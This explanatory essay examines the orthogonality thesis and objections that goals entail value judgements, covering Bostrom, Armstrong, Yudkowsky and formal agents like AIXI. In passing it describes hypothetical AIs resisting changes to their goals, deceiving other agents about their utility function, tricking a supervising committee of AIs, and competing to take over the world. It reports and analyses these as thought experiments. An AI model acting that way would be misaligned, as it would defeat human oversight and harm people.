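# The orthogonality thesis and the objection that goals cannot be separated from value judgements

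## The thesis, the objection and the terms needed to judge them

The orthogonality thesis is, roughly, the claim that an agent's intelligence does not determine its goals, so a very intelligent agent could have almost any goal, including one that people would find pointless or appalling. Writers on artificial intelligence care about the thesis because, if it is true, nobody can assume that a machine much smarter than its makers would come to want something sensible just because it is smart.

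Critics reply that goals cannot easily be separated from value judgements. They argue that an agent is already judging some things to be good or worth doing when it has a goal, works out what the goal amounts to, chooses a way of reaching it or just thinks well about its situation. If so, intelligence may bring some values with it. The dispute continues, and *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) rejects the separation of intelligence from values as highly unrealistic, on the ground that what an organism learns depends on what it needs to survive and flourish.

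### Bostrom's wording

The standard statement of the thesis comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *The Superintelligent Will* (2012): "Intelligence and final goals are orthogonal axes along which possible agents can freely vary." Bostrom added that, "in principle", an agent with "more or less any level of intelligence" could have "more or less any final goal".

Orthogonal means at right angles, like the axes of a graph. If one axis is intelligence and the other is goals, each point is a possible agent, and moving along one axis doesn't require moving along the other. Müller and Cannon (2021), who criticise how others use the thesis, illustrate it in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* with chess computers, which differ in strength but all have the same goal. They also warn that the graph is only a metaphor, since it is doubtful that either goals or intelligence could be ordered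 along a single dimension.

The phrase "more or less" allows for exceptions, and Bostrom names a few. A very dim system might lack the memory to hold a very complex goal. A system may also need some processing power before it counts as having a goal, because a goal has to be connected to how the system makes decisions. And a mind that can rewrite itself and urgently wants to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long. Bostrom treats these as qualifications that don't undermine the main idea. The words "in principle" limit the claim to logical possibility, so some combinations could still be very hard to build. The thesis also has stronger and weaker versions, and an objection that refutes one may not refute another.

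### Final goals, instrumental goals and paperclips

An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal because it serves a further goal. Few people value filing a tax return for its own sake, for example; they do it to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals. The same thing can be a final goal for one agent and an instrumental goal for another. Bostrom observes that humans often value their own survival for itself, while a machine might care about surviving only because it cannot otherwise finish its work.

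The thesis concerns only final goals. Instrumental goals do change with intelligence, since an agent that learns more about the world will drop some means and adopt others. So if a smarter agent would want different things, that bears on the thesis only if the new wants are final goals. This can be hard to tell with people, and Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, allowed that a human being may have no identifiable top goal. He thought that a machine's goals could be much more clearly structured.

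That paper also contains an early version of what became the standard example, the paperclip maximiser. Bostrom imagined a superintelligence, meaning an intellect that vastly outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, whose only goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It would resist any attempt to change this goal. In his story, a well-meaning team of programmers makes a big mistake in designing the goal system, and the machine, without malice, starts turning first the earth and then growing portions of space into paperclip factories. According to *paperclip maximizer* (2022), paperclips were chosen because nobody is likely to build such a machine and because the goal carries little emotional load compared with, say, curing cancer or winning wars. Counting the grains of sand on Boracay, another of Bostrom's examples, would do as well.

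*An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* (Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström, 2020) uses the example to separate the two kinds of goal. Its paperclip maximiser starts out less intelligent than a human but bright enough to see that a smarter version of itself would eventually make more paperclips. It therefore sets out to become smarter, without caring about intelligence as such. The paper adds that if the machine is about to turn a person into paperclips, it might help the person to point out a mathematical error in its plan, if there is one. Otherwise the only useful argument is that sparing the person will lead to more paperclips in the end.

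### Utility and expected utility

A utility function represents a goal by giving each outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes the agent prefers. For the paperclip maximiser, the number rises with the count of paperclips in existence and depends on nothing else. Human happiness, beauty and the machine's own survival affect the number only by changing that count.

Agents seldom know for certain what their actions will lead to, so they need some way of comparing gambles. The usual method is to work out the expected utility of each action, which is the average utility of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities:

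EU(a) = Σ P(o|a) × U(o)

Here *a* is an action and *o* is one of its possible outcomes. P(o|a) is the probability of that outcome if the agent takes the action, and U(o) is the outcome's utility. Under the rule, the agent multiplies each outcome's probability by its utility, adds up the results (Σ), and takes the action with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* treats this as a theory of how people should decide, and Müller and Cannon point out that real people often decide otherwise.

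Suppose a paperclip maximiser has to choose between two machines. The old one is certain to make 70 paperclips. The new one has an 80% chance of making 100 and a 20% chance of breaking down before making any. The old machine's expected utility is 1 × 70 = 70, and the new one's is 0.8 × 100 + 0.2 × 0 = 80, so the agent takes the new machine. Now take a second agent, which wants 50 paperclips and has no use for more, so its utility is 1 for any outcome with at least 50 and 0 for the rest. For this agent, the old machine's expected utility is 1 and the new one's is 0.8, so it takes the old machine. Both agents could loosely be described as wanting paperclips, and they have the same beliefs about the machines, yet they choose differently without either making a mistake.

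The formula represents the agent's beliefs about the world in P and what it cares about in U, and either can change without the other. The thesis relies on this separation, but the formula is not evidence for the thesis, because classical decision theory assumes the separation at the outset. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* criticizes the theory for this assumption. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* describes the theory as a minimal account of rationality that sets aside the question of which desires are appropriate.

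The word "utility" is also ambiguous. In a summary of the theory reproduced on the Diversity Reading List, Rachael Briggs describes an outcome's utility as measuring how far it is "preferred, or preferable, to the alternatives". An outcome is preferred if some agent favours it, but calling it preferable suggests that it deserves to be favoured, which is already an evaluation. The paperclip maximiser needs a utility function only in the first sense.

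### Why "intelligence" and not "rationality"

Bostrom uses "intelligence" to mean, roughly, instrumental reasoning, or "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general". This is close to the definition by the AI researchers Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter that *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) adopts, in which intelligence measures "an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". Neither definition restricts what the goals are, so the same skill would serve someone who wanted to quit smoking or someone who wanted to smoke more. Way's *Instrumental Rationality* uses the example of quitting. Someone who decides to give up smoking would be rational to stop buying cigarettes and to spend less time around other smokers, and irrational to take no steps at all.

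Bostrom avoids calling this skill rationality because some philosophers, when they call people rational, are partly approving of what those people want. *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)*, a 2014 post on the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, gives the example of a person whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. A philosopher may well find this person irrational, but an economist typically will not, as long as the person's preferences are logically ordered and the person acts on them. Bostrom's "intelligence" is closer to the economist's notion, but it also requires the agent to be very good at getting what it wants.

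Bostrom takes his example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) imagined a man with Future-Tuesday-Indifference. This man cares about his future pains and pleasures in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to any that will fall on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday comes he minds the agony as much as anybody would. Parfit argues that such a preference is irrational. Bostrom takes no side on that. His argument requires only that the preference does not make the man unintelligent, and it seems that the man could still be an excellent planner who, for instance, efficiently books all his painful dental work for Tuesdays.

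The word "reason" raises the same difficulty. The man may lack some sensitivity to what Parfit would call objective reasons. A fully rational agent might need that sensitivity, but the man can plan superbly without it. Bostrom also has a practical motive for using the narrower word. He wants to predict what powerful systems would do, and a system could be very powerful even if it failed every test of prudence or morality.

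"Intelligence" has a stipulated meaning in the thesis, and a critic may accept the thesis under that definition and still think the definition leaves out something important. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) suggests counting the ability to determine which goals are worth pursuing as a form of intelligence, so that an intelligent agent could disagree with the goals its designers gave it. Müller and Cannon distinguish instrumental intelligence, the skill Bostrom describes, from general intelligence, which also includes the ability to look beyond a task and reflect on the goals themselves.

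### Hume on reason and the passions

The idea that reason serves ends it does not choose is much older than computers. Its best-known statement comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, who wrote in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*, that "Reason is, and ought only to be the slave of the passions". By passions he meant desires and aversions as well as emotions. He argued that reason discovers what causes what, but that these discoveries do not move people unless they already care about the cause or the effect. He allowed that people call a passion unreasonable when it rests on a belief in something that does not exist, or when it leads someone to choose means that will not achieve the end. Even then, he thought, the fault lies in the judgement. A man who longs for a fruit because he thinks it delicious stops longing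 for it once somebody convinces him that it is not. Without such an error, reason has nothing to correct, so Hume concluded that it is not contrary to reason to prefer the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume’s Moral Philosophy*, interpreters still disagree about whether he thought that reason even requires people to take the means to their ends. Bostrom draws on Hume for support but maintains that the orthogonality thesis could be true even if Hume was wrong.

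### Descriptive, evaluative and moral judgements

Much of the dispute depends on what kind of judgement an agent has to make. "This route is faster" is descriptive and can be confirmed by timing the journey. "This route is better" is evaluative because it ranks the route against others by some standard, which may be fuel cost for a haulier and few lorries for a cyclist. "This route is wrong" is a moral judgement if the speaker means that nobody should drive that way because, say, it runs across a playground, but it is descriptive if the speaker only means that the road leads to a different town. Moral judgements are one kind of evaluative judgement among many. A burglar who decides that the back window is a better way in than the front door has made an evaluative judgement, but not a moral one.

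A statement that uses the word "better" may be a description, an evaluation or a moral judgement. Müller and Cannon list thoughts that might or might not occur to an imaginary, hugely improved version of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go. One is that the more the system dominates the world, the better its chances of achieving its goals. This describes probabilities, since "better" here just means "higher". Another, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, is an evaluation, though hardly a moral one. Most people would see a moral judgement in the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, everything else being equal.

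Many philosophers, following a common reading of Hume, hold that no evaluative conclusion follows from purely factual premises. For example, "this route is better" does not follow from "this route is faster" without the added premise that saving time is worth something. The critics argue that an intelligent agent must keep adding premises of this kind. Even if they are right, that leaves open whether the added value has to be morally good or can be any value the agent happens to have. A paperclip maximiser that ranks factories by their output has a standard for "better" that is not a moral one.

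### Four forms of the objection

The claim that goals cannot be separated from evaluation covers several different arguments, and one of them might apply to an agent even if another does not.

1. To have a goal at all is already to judge it good in some way, a view that philosophers call the guise of the good.
2. Many goals start out vague, and an agent can turn a vague goal into one definite enough to act on, a step known as specification, only by evaluating the different things the goal might mean.
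3. Several paths usually lead to a goal, each with its own costs, risks and side effects, and choosing among them takes values that the goal does not supply.
4. General intelligence includes the ability to judge goals as well as to serve them, so an agent that had it could question its own final goal and perhaps give it up.

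## Which version of the thesis is being claimed

People use the name "orthogonality thesis" for at least five different claims, and an objection that refutes one of them may leave the rest standing. From roughly the weakest to the strongest, they are:

1. Possibility: highly intelligent agents with more or less any final goal could exist.
2. Buildability: if humans can build highly intelligent machines at all, they could build them with more or less any final goal.
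3. No added difficulty: pursuing an odd goal is no harder than working out how to achieve it.
4. Stability: an agent could keep its goal in any environment.
5. Likelihood: actual AI development will probably produce machines with bad goals.

The order is only rough, because the likelihood claim doesn't imply the others. Bad goals could be likely even if most strange goals were impossible, as long as a few bad ones were easy to produce by accident.

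Critics sometimes set out to refute one version of the thesis but argue against another. *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* defines the thesis as a claim about what an intelligent agent could pursue "in theory", then objects that paperclip scenarios are "highly unrealistic". A scenario can be highly unrealistic and still be possible in theory. The paper's argument from evolved organisms would count against the possibility claim only if no other kind of intelligence could exist.

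### What "more or less" excludes

Bostrom claims only that a highly intelligent agent could have almost any goal. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an online article that sets out the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky's version, treats the thesis as a claim about the whole range of possible designs, so one design that cannot have a certain goal is not a counterexample. For instance, AIXI-tl, a theoretical agent, can care only about its own sensory data, such as a reward signal, and nobody could easily adapt it to want large diamonds in the outside world. To refute the possibility claim, a critic has to show that there is a substantial range of goals that no highly intelligent agent could have, whatever its design.

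A few goals seem to be closed in this way. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, defends the thesis but concedes at the start that, "taken literally", it is false. One of his examples draws on the logician Kurt Gödel, who proved that any consistent set of axioms strong enough for arithmetic leaves some true statement unprovable. If an agent wants to prove the statement of this kind that belongs to a smarter version of itself, the statement it has to prove changes each time it becomes smarter. Like Bostrom, Armstrong sets aside agents that want to be less intelligent, and he finds it hard to see how such an agent could have become intelligent. Finally, he excludes goals so complex that an agent couldn't function with them, such as a goal that takes five planets' worth of material to write down, or one that takes the agent twenty years to look up each time.

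*How Weak Is the Orthogonality Thesis?* (2014) argues that exceptions like these defeat the thesis because they rule out countless combinations of intelligence and goal. It notes that Bostrom called the constraints "weak" in 2012, then dropped the word from his 2014 book *Superintelligence* while keeping the conclusion. This is a fair objection to the words "freely vary". But most of the excluded cases pair an unintelligent mind with an elaborate goal or involve a goal about the agent's own intelligence, and a desire for paperclips fits neither description. The post also accepts that goals could vary far more than people would guess from knowing humans and animals. Similarly, a commenter on *beliefs are chosen to serve goals* declares the thesis "stone-dead" because some goals don't fit into simple models of the world, but Bostrom had already allowed for such exceptions by writing "more or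 less".

More troubling, the list of exceptions could keep growing. A sceptic commenting on Arbital's article noticed that defenders don't count circular preferences as goals. (An agent has circular preferences if it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A.) If defenders exclude every goal that turns out to be incompatible with intelligence, the thesis becomes the tautology that powerful agents can have whatever goals powerful agents can have. A defender replied that the arguments about AI risk don't depend on circular preferences, since neither a paperclip maximiser nor a friendly machine needs them. That seems right, but defenders would have to be able to say the same of every further exception. A critic who wants to affect the argument about risk should therefore look for a reason to exclude goals that are simple, coherent and harmful.

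### Minds that people could build

A mind might be possible even if humans could never build it, so Armstrong argues for buildability separately. He offers constructions of his own and says that his arguments make buildability more likely but do not prove it. He names two ways buildability could fail. Incompleteness means that no superintelligence designed by humans could have goals from certain large categories. Convergence, the stronger claim, means that all such superintelligences would end up with one of a small set of goals. People who expect every clever machine to turn out kind rely on a version of convergence.

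Neither failure would necessarily be good news. According to Arbital, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano thinks that perhaps only some goals can remain stable in powerful systems that reflect on themselves. He doesn't think this is the most likely outcome, but he gives it significant probability. The stable goals might, for example, all concern the system's own sense data, because trainers could not adequately supervise anything else. In that case, neither making paperclips nor promoting human welfare would be a stable goal. In a comment on the article, Christiano wrote that "most plausible failures of orthogonality are bad news, perhaps very bad news". A critic who refutes buildability therefore still has to say which goals remain.

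### No difficulty beyond the goal itself

Under Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis, a paperclip maximiser is possible and also need not be twisted, inefficient or unable to reflect on itself. Such an agent is "as tractable as the goal", meaning that the only difficulty is finding actions that would achieve the goal.

Arbital explains the strong form by imagining that aliens offer humanity a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip. People would have no special trouble estimating how many paperclips a plan would yield or searching for better plans, and they would still harvest food in the meantime. According to the strong form, an agent that wants paperclips for their own sake can be at least as good at making them as people who do it for the money. The strong form doesn't require an agent that could achieve what nobody could do even for money, such as making the number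 of apples on a table both even and odd.

The strong form would be false if wanting paperclips for their own sake made an agent less capable. For example, the agent might keep its goal only because a defect stopped it from noticing how pointless the goal is, and the same defect might make it a worse planner. An agent paid to make paperclips would not need the defect, since it could admit that paperclips are pointless and carry on for the money. Arbital also counts any special difficulty in keeping the goal, or in designing successors that share it, against the strong form. Critics who think that good reasoning includes judging one's own goals can challenge the strong form more easily than the possibility claim, because they need to show only that the goal makes a paperclip maximiser less capable, not that such an agent cannot exist.

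It isn't obvious how large a loss of efficiency would refute the strong form. In the comments, Yudkowsky suggested that orthogonality is true if a paperclip maximiser could be, say, 95% as cognitively efficient as any other agent with the same resources. Christiano had in mind a stricter standard, which requires the gap to shrink to nothing as systems become more sophisticated, and he thought Yudkowsky's 99% confidence was much too high. One of his reasons was that a complex goal has to be stored and communicated inside the machine, so an agent with such a goal may have to do slightly more work. He thought this was much more likely to affect an agent with human values than a paperclip maximiser.

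Christiano nevertheless doubted that a small gap would matter much. In his toy model, two projects compete to take over the world, and the more productive one wins. Productivity varies at random, with a standard deviation of a factor of two. A project with a 5% handicap wins about 48% of the time. If he is right, a critic could refute the strict version of the thesis without much reducing the danger.

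### When an agent gains by changing its goal

Miller and colleagues find Bostrom's phrase "can freely vary" ambiguous. Their weak thesis is that for more or less any pairing of intelligence and final goal, there are environments in which the two are compatible. Their strong thesis is that the two are compatible in every environment. Yudkowsky uses "strong" differently, for a claim about how difficult it is to have a goal rather than the environment in which an agent keeps it.

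An agent normally has a good reason to keep its goal. A paperclip maximiser that considers switching to thumbtacks will judge each goal by how many paperclips it leads to, and its current goal is likely to lead to more. Other agents can change which goal leads to more paperclips. Miller and colleagues describe a game in which an artificial agent promises to reward a woman called Alice if she plays Nice rather than Mean. They give no numbers, so suppose that the agent wants only paperclips and will make 100 if Alice plays Nice and 40 if she plays Mean. Giving the reward would leave it with 10 fewer paperclips.

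Once Alice has played Nice, the agent can pay her and end up with 90 paperclips, or break its promise and have 100. Since it cares only about paperclips, it will break the promise. Alice can work this out beforehand, and she would play Nice only for the reward, so she plays Mean and the agent gets 40 paperclips.

Now suppose that the agent first rewrites its utility function, in a way that Alice can check, so that breaking a promise lowers its utility by 50 units. If Alice plays Nice, the agent then gets 90 units of utility from paying her and 100 − 50 = 50 from cheating. Alice knows that the agent will pay, so she plays Nice. The agent ends up with 90 paperclips instead of 40, so the change was worth making by the standard of its old utility function.

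Miller and colleagues think that three conditions account for most changes of this kind. The agent must expect the change to serve its old utility function better, it must care how others will treat it, and those others must be able to observe its new utility function at least partly. If the agent could trick Alice into believing it had changed, it would get 100 paperclips and have no reason to change.

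An agent not intelligent enough to understand the game wouldn't make the change, so its final goals depend partly on its intelligence. This is a counterexample to the strong thesis, as Miller and colleagues define it, but not to the weak one. They accept that an agent far more powerful than everyone around it can keep its goal, because it need not worry about how others treat it. When many equal rivals compete to survive, however, they expect agents to give up almost everything they originally wanted in favour of whatever best influences the others. *Natural selection defeats the orthogonality thesis* compares an AI's initial goal under competition to a pencil balanced on its point. This argument is also about whether goals are stable, not about which minds are possible.

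This agent comes to value keeping promises, which sounds like a moral improvement, only because doing so leads to more paperclips. In other circumstances the same reasoning would lead it to quite different values. Miller and colleagues imagine a paperclip maximiser that expects to meet hostile agents and therefore visibly makes itself hate green paperclips. Its enemies make green paperclips to hurt it, and the universe ends up with more paperclips. In another case, a paperclip maximiser and a thumbtack maximiser form an alliance and agree to value both products equally. A powerful third agent then threatens war unless they learn to hate paperclips. They agree because, by their new shared standard, the extra thumbtacks outweigh the loss of every paperclip, and so two voluntary changes leave the paperclip maximiser wanting the opposite of what it first wanted.

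In 2012 Bostrom listed social signalling among the reasons an agent might change its final goals. His example was an agent that makes honouring its commitments a final goal so that others will trust it. He never claimed that final goals are stable in every environment, and Armstrong likewise declined to argue that intelligence and goals vary freely over time.

### From possible to likely

A combination of intelligence and goals can be possible without being likely, just as a shuffled pack of cards could come out in perfect order but probably won't. The word "orthogonal" can suggest a stronger claim, since in statistics it often means uncorrelated. On that reading, a machine's intelligence is no evidence about its goals, and someone might infer that a superintelligence will almost certainly have a goal that leaves no room for human beings, because most conceivable goals are of that kind. This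 reasoning needs a further premise about how machines get their goals.

Critics charge that advocates defend the modest claim and then use the probabilistic one. The sceptic on Arbital's page complained that the thesis is "true-but-useless" when people defend it and "useful-but-implausible" when they draw conclusions from it, and that they may not notice the switch. *No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure* accepts that a brilliant paperclip maximiser is logically possible, but objects that people also use the example to suggest that a stupid goal would survive reflection in the systems people actually build. The post doubts this because it expects competition to favour agents that value intelligence itself. Bostrom's 2012 paper makes it easy to move from one claim to the other by remarking that an AI with a simple goal, such as counting grains of sand, would be easier to create than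 one with human-like values. That may be true, but it is a claim about engineering, and the orthogonality thesis does not support it.

Defenders reply that the modest claim was only meant to show that a clever machine isn't guaranteed to be good. Armstrong expects a particular team to build the first AIs, using particular methods that probably aim at a narrow range of goals. He therefore writes that, for designers, the thesis is "mainly limited to a warning" that intelligence doesn't guarantee good goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) likewise uses the thesis as the premise that great skill at means-ends reasoning doesn't guarantee any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power.

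This answers the charge when writers make only the modest claim. It also means that anyone who thinks a catastrophe is likely needs other evidence, such as how often training produces the wrong goal and how badly wrong that goal is. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) finds the existing evidence too weak. The known cases of learning the wrong goal, such as collecting keys and ignoring the chests, often involve very simple systems, and the paper points out that any current language model could explain the mistake. However, a model that can explain a mistake may still be willing to make it. A commenter on *orthogonality is expensive* suggests that development could even favour friendly machines, if progress were very slow, the machines were not deceptive and people deleted those that misbehaved.

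Critics who object that goals involve value judgements also have to prove different things against different versions of the thesis. To restore the assurance that intelligence brings goodness, they must show that every highly intelligent agent would make good moral judgements, because a single exception is enough to remove that assurance. They need only show that the values machines pick up in training are usually good to answer the likelihood claim.

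| Version | What would refute it | What it implies for risk, if true |
|---|---|---|
| Possibility | A broad range of manageable goals that no highly intelligent agent could have | Intelligence alone doesn't guarantee good goals |
| Buildability | Large categories of goals that no human method could produce | Builders' choices and mistakes matter |
| No added difficulty | Odd goals that make an agent less capable than one paid to pursue them | A bad goal wouldn't make a machine weaker |
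| Stability | An environment in which intelligent agents gain by changing their goals, as in the game with Alice | A goal, good or bad, could last in any surroundings |
| Likelihood | Evidence that development usually produces good or harmless goals | Harm is probable unless developers prevent it |

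## The case that any goal can be joined to intelligence

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis give several arguments, which support different versions of it. The simplest, which supports the possibility claim, is that one could take an agent that maximises expected utility and replace its utility function without changing its beliefs.

### One planner with three goals

Suppose a planner controls a small factory and some land, and has worked out what each of three plans would produce. To keep things simple, it is certain of its predictions.

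| Plan | Paperclips | Trees | Smaller of the two numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| C | 5 | 90 | 5 |

If the planner's utility is the number of paperclips, it chooses plan A. If its utility is the number of trees, it chooses plan C. If its utility is the smaller of the two numbers, it chooses plan B, which scores 40, while plan A scores 0 and plan C scores 5. Changing the goal changes how the planner ranks the plans but not what it expects them to produce. Whichever goal it has, it expects plan A to produce 100 paperclips and no trees.

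Armstrong points out that if programmers build an AI on this model, the thesis is trivially true of it, because they could write in any other utility function. He contrasts this with a utility function that only summarises preferences an agent already has. An economist might describe a shopper's choices with a utility function, but nobody can remove it from the shopper and put in another. Neural networks and humans have no separate utility function of the kind the planner has, so the example doesn't show that their goals are as easy to replace.

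Researchers have, however, built agents that work much like the planner. *Fast Adaptation with Behavioral Foundation Models* (2025) describes agents that learn from records of how an environment changes, without receiving any rewards. Afterwards someone specifies a reward function, and the agent produces approximately optimal behaviour for it without further learning or planning. This is possible because the expected total reward splits into two parts:

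Q = M × r

Here M represents how often the agent will be in each state if it behaves in a certain way, with later visits counting for less. The reward for each state is r, and Q is the total reward the agent can expect. M corresponds to the planner's predictions, and changing r doesn't alter it. According to *On Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning* (2025), Touati and colleagues tested such agents on simulated control tasks the agents had not been trained for, and they did about 80% as well as the best methods trained fully on each task.

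These agents can take on a wide range of goals, but what an agent has learned can limit that range. *Task Inference Beyond Least Squares in Behavioral Foundation Models* (2026) explains that the agent's behaviour is guaranteed to be optimal if the reward function is a weighted sum of the features the agent has learned to recognise. Suppose the only features were the number of paperclips and the number of trees, and both had positive weights. For plan B to beat plan A, a tree would have to count for more than 1.5 times as much as a paperclip. For plan B to beat plan C, a tree would have to count for less than 0.7 times as much. No pair of weights does both, so this agent could not pursue the goal of maximising the smaller number, even though it predicts all three plans perfectly. These agents are therefore evidence for buildability, but only in narrow environments and for goals that their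 features can express.

### AIXI

Armstrong argues that an agent with almost any goal could also be extremely intelligent. His example is AIXI, a theoretical agent devised by Marcus Hutter that maximises whatever reward it receives. He says that any goal can be paired with a reward signal if its achievement can be measured.

Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent called AIXI that knows nothing about its environment at the start. In each cycle it acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It considers every computer program that could be generating those observations and rewards, and discards the ones that don't fit its history so far. It gives each remaining program of length ℓ bits a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so if a 10-bit program and a 20-bit program both fit, it treats the shorter one as about a thousand times more likely.

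For a fixed series of actions, AIXI's estimate of the value is:

V = Σ 2^(−ℓ(q)) × (r_k + … + r_m)

The sum runs over every remaining program q, and r_k to r_m are the rewards that q would produce from the present cycle, k, to the last one, m. Hutter's full formula also lets the agent adapt its later actions to what it observes. The sum has the same form as expected utility, with the programs' weights in place of the probabilities and the total reward in place of the utility.

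No computer could run AIXI, because it would have to consider infinitely many programs. Some of these never produce the next output, and Alan Turing proved that no general method can identify all of those. A computer could keep improving its estimate of what AIXI would do, but it could not tell when the estimate had become correct. Hutter therefore designed a limited version, AIXItl, which considers only programs of up to l bits and gives each a time t. Its computing time is of the order of t × 2^l. If l is 100 bits, about enough to store a dozen letters, this is more than 10^30 times t. Computers can run cruder approximations. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, reports that a single program learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

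Armstrong calls AIXI the theoretically best agent, but *From AGI to ASI* (2026) explains that other agents can do better in a particular environment. AIXI is best in the sense that no agent gets a higher average reward across all computable environments, when simpler ones count for more. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) remarks that nobody would want to be a passenger in a car driven by AIXI, since it would start with no knowledge of our world. Hutter also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other agent does at least as well in every environment and better in some. But *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every way of behaving is Pareto optimal across these environments. None of this matters much to the thesis, which requires a very intelligent agent, not the best one.

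A more serious objection is that AIXI assumes the separation it is supposed to demonstrate. Its reward comes from outside because Hutter expects humans to be the environment, and he writes that "we want to dictate what is good and what is wrong". On this view people do all the evaluating, and AIXI only collects the reward. Legg and Hutter's standard measure of intelligence also relies on outside reward, since it averages an agent's reward across environments. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) notes that the lowest possible score goes to AIXI's "twin sister", which tries to get as little reward as it can. The twin predicts and plans as well as AIXI, so a measure that gives it the lowest score does not treat intelligence as independent of goals. Defenders of the thesis have to judge each agent's skill by its own goal, and by that standard AIXI and its twin are equally skilled.

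Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, replace AIXI's external reward with a utility function that assigns a number to each possible history of actions and observations. They prove that a best policy exists as long as this function is continuous, which roughly means that events in the very distant future make almost no difference to it. Without that condition, there may be no best policy. In their example, an agent can press a button once, and pressing it at step t is worth 1 − 1/t. The agent can always do better by waiting one more step, but it gets nothing if it waits forever. The words "more or less" in the thesis must allow for this exception too, which doesn't depend on whether the goal is good.

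Somebody still has to choose the utility function, and that function still ranks what the agent observes, which may not match the number of paperclips in the world. But there is a more direct answer to the charge of assuming the conclusion. Arbital points out that claims about what every possible mind must want are plainly false of agents defined by such formulas. If a critic says that no intelligent agent could have separate parts for its goals and its intelligence, a consistent description of one that does is a counterexample, even if its designer separated them on purpose. This answer works less well against a critic who says only that an agent with limited computing power cannot keep them separate, because AIXI has no such limits.

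### Armstrong's three steps

Armstrong's first step, which starts from AIXI, is to show that very intelligent agents with more or less any goal are possible both in theory and physically. To get from theoretical to physical possibility, he imagines an AIXI-like super-agent with some goal G. Its task is to produce the most effective design for an agent that could exist in our world and would achieve G. Armstrong argues that it doesn't matter that the super-agent itself is impossible, because the agent it designs would be possible.

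But even an unlimited designer can't design something that cannot exist, so the super-agent succeeds only if an effective physical agent with goal G is possible, which is what the argument was meant to establish. The thought experiment does rule out the objection that the designers weren't clever enough.

Armstrong then lists what a person who denies the thesis has to accept. There must be some goal G that no efficient real-world algorithm could have. The super-agent must fail to design such an algorithm, and so must a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong motive. That society could not achieve G by its own efforts either, nor could any alien society. Neither reward training nor evolution could produce an efficient agent with goal G. Armstrong finds all of these claims extraordinarily strong, but he also says that they derive from the claim that no such algorithm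 exists, so they are not independent evidence. A critic with a good reason to believe that claim can accept the rest. The human society is the most useful example because people know something about what societies can do, and one with enough motivation could surely make a great many paperclips.

The second step concerns machines of roughly human intelligence. Armstrong assumes that people can build them and argues that their goals could then vary enormously. Human goals already do, and a digital copy of a saint's or a serial killer's brain would have the same goals as the original. People will also pursue nearly anything as a means to something else. Someone with a gun to their head will fill in forms or put sharks into tanks without becoming any less intelligent, and an employee will do much the same for a salary. Armstrong proposes building the threat into the machine. A simple component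 would measure progress towards a goal G and punish the rest of the machine for failure, while a human-level component would work hard at G to avoid the punishment.

Whether G is then a final goal depends on what counts as the agent. The capable component wants only to escape punishment. Armstrong looks at the whole machine and uses an informal test: an agent has a goal if it brings about similar outcomes from very different starting points. By that test the machine has goal G. A critic who thinks that having a goal means seeing it as good could reply that no part of the machine sees G as good. Armstrong expects that a human-like component would in time adopt G as its own, as hostages sometimes take up their captors' cause. The method also works only for goals that the simple component can measure without being fooled.

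The third step extends the result to superintelligences that people build, either directly or through other machines. Armstrong thinks the thesis looks most vulnerable here, since the building process might cause goals to converge on a few. He replies that builders who wanted goal G would do everything they could to prevent this, so the thesis would be false only if even builders who knew of the danger and designed against it failed every time.

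His most persuasive argument at this step involves an oracle, a superintelligent system that accurately answers questions about the world. Someone could connect an oracle to a human-level AI with goal G. The AI would ask what each plan would lead to, then take the plan that best served G. In the factory example, the oracle would fill in the table and the AI would rank the plans. The AI could also ask the oracle to suggest plans, so it would not be limited to those a human-level intelligence could think of. Anyone who denies the thesis therefore has to say either that nobody could build an oracle or that its answers would somehow be useless to an agent with the wrong goal.

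Armstrong also imagines a committee of human-level AIs that supervises a superintelligence and keeps it working on the goal G. He admits that this fails if the superintelligence is clever enough to trick any committee. Someone who denies the thesis must hold that a superintelligence would always be clever enough to do this, and that no other method of controlling its goals would work.

An early draft by Armstrong claimed that if humans can build human-level AIs, "we can build them with any goal". The published version narrows this to "an extremely broad spectrum of goals", which the arguments support better. They make a good case that AIs with such varied goals are possible and a reasonable case that humans could build them.

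### A planner who works for money

Yudkowsky's argument about aliens who pay for paperclips is meant to support the stronger claim that an odd goal adds no difficulty of its own. A person working for the money would need to answer factual questions about which plans yield the most paperclips, and the answers don't depend on why anybody asks. An agent could therefore answer them equally well without being paid, and carry out the plan that yields the most paperclips because that is how it works.

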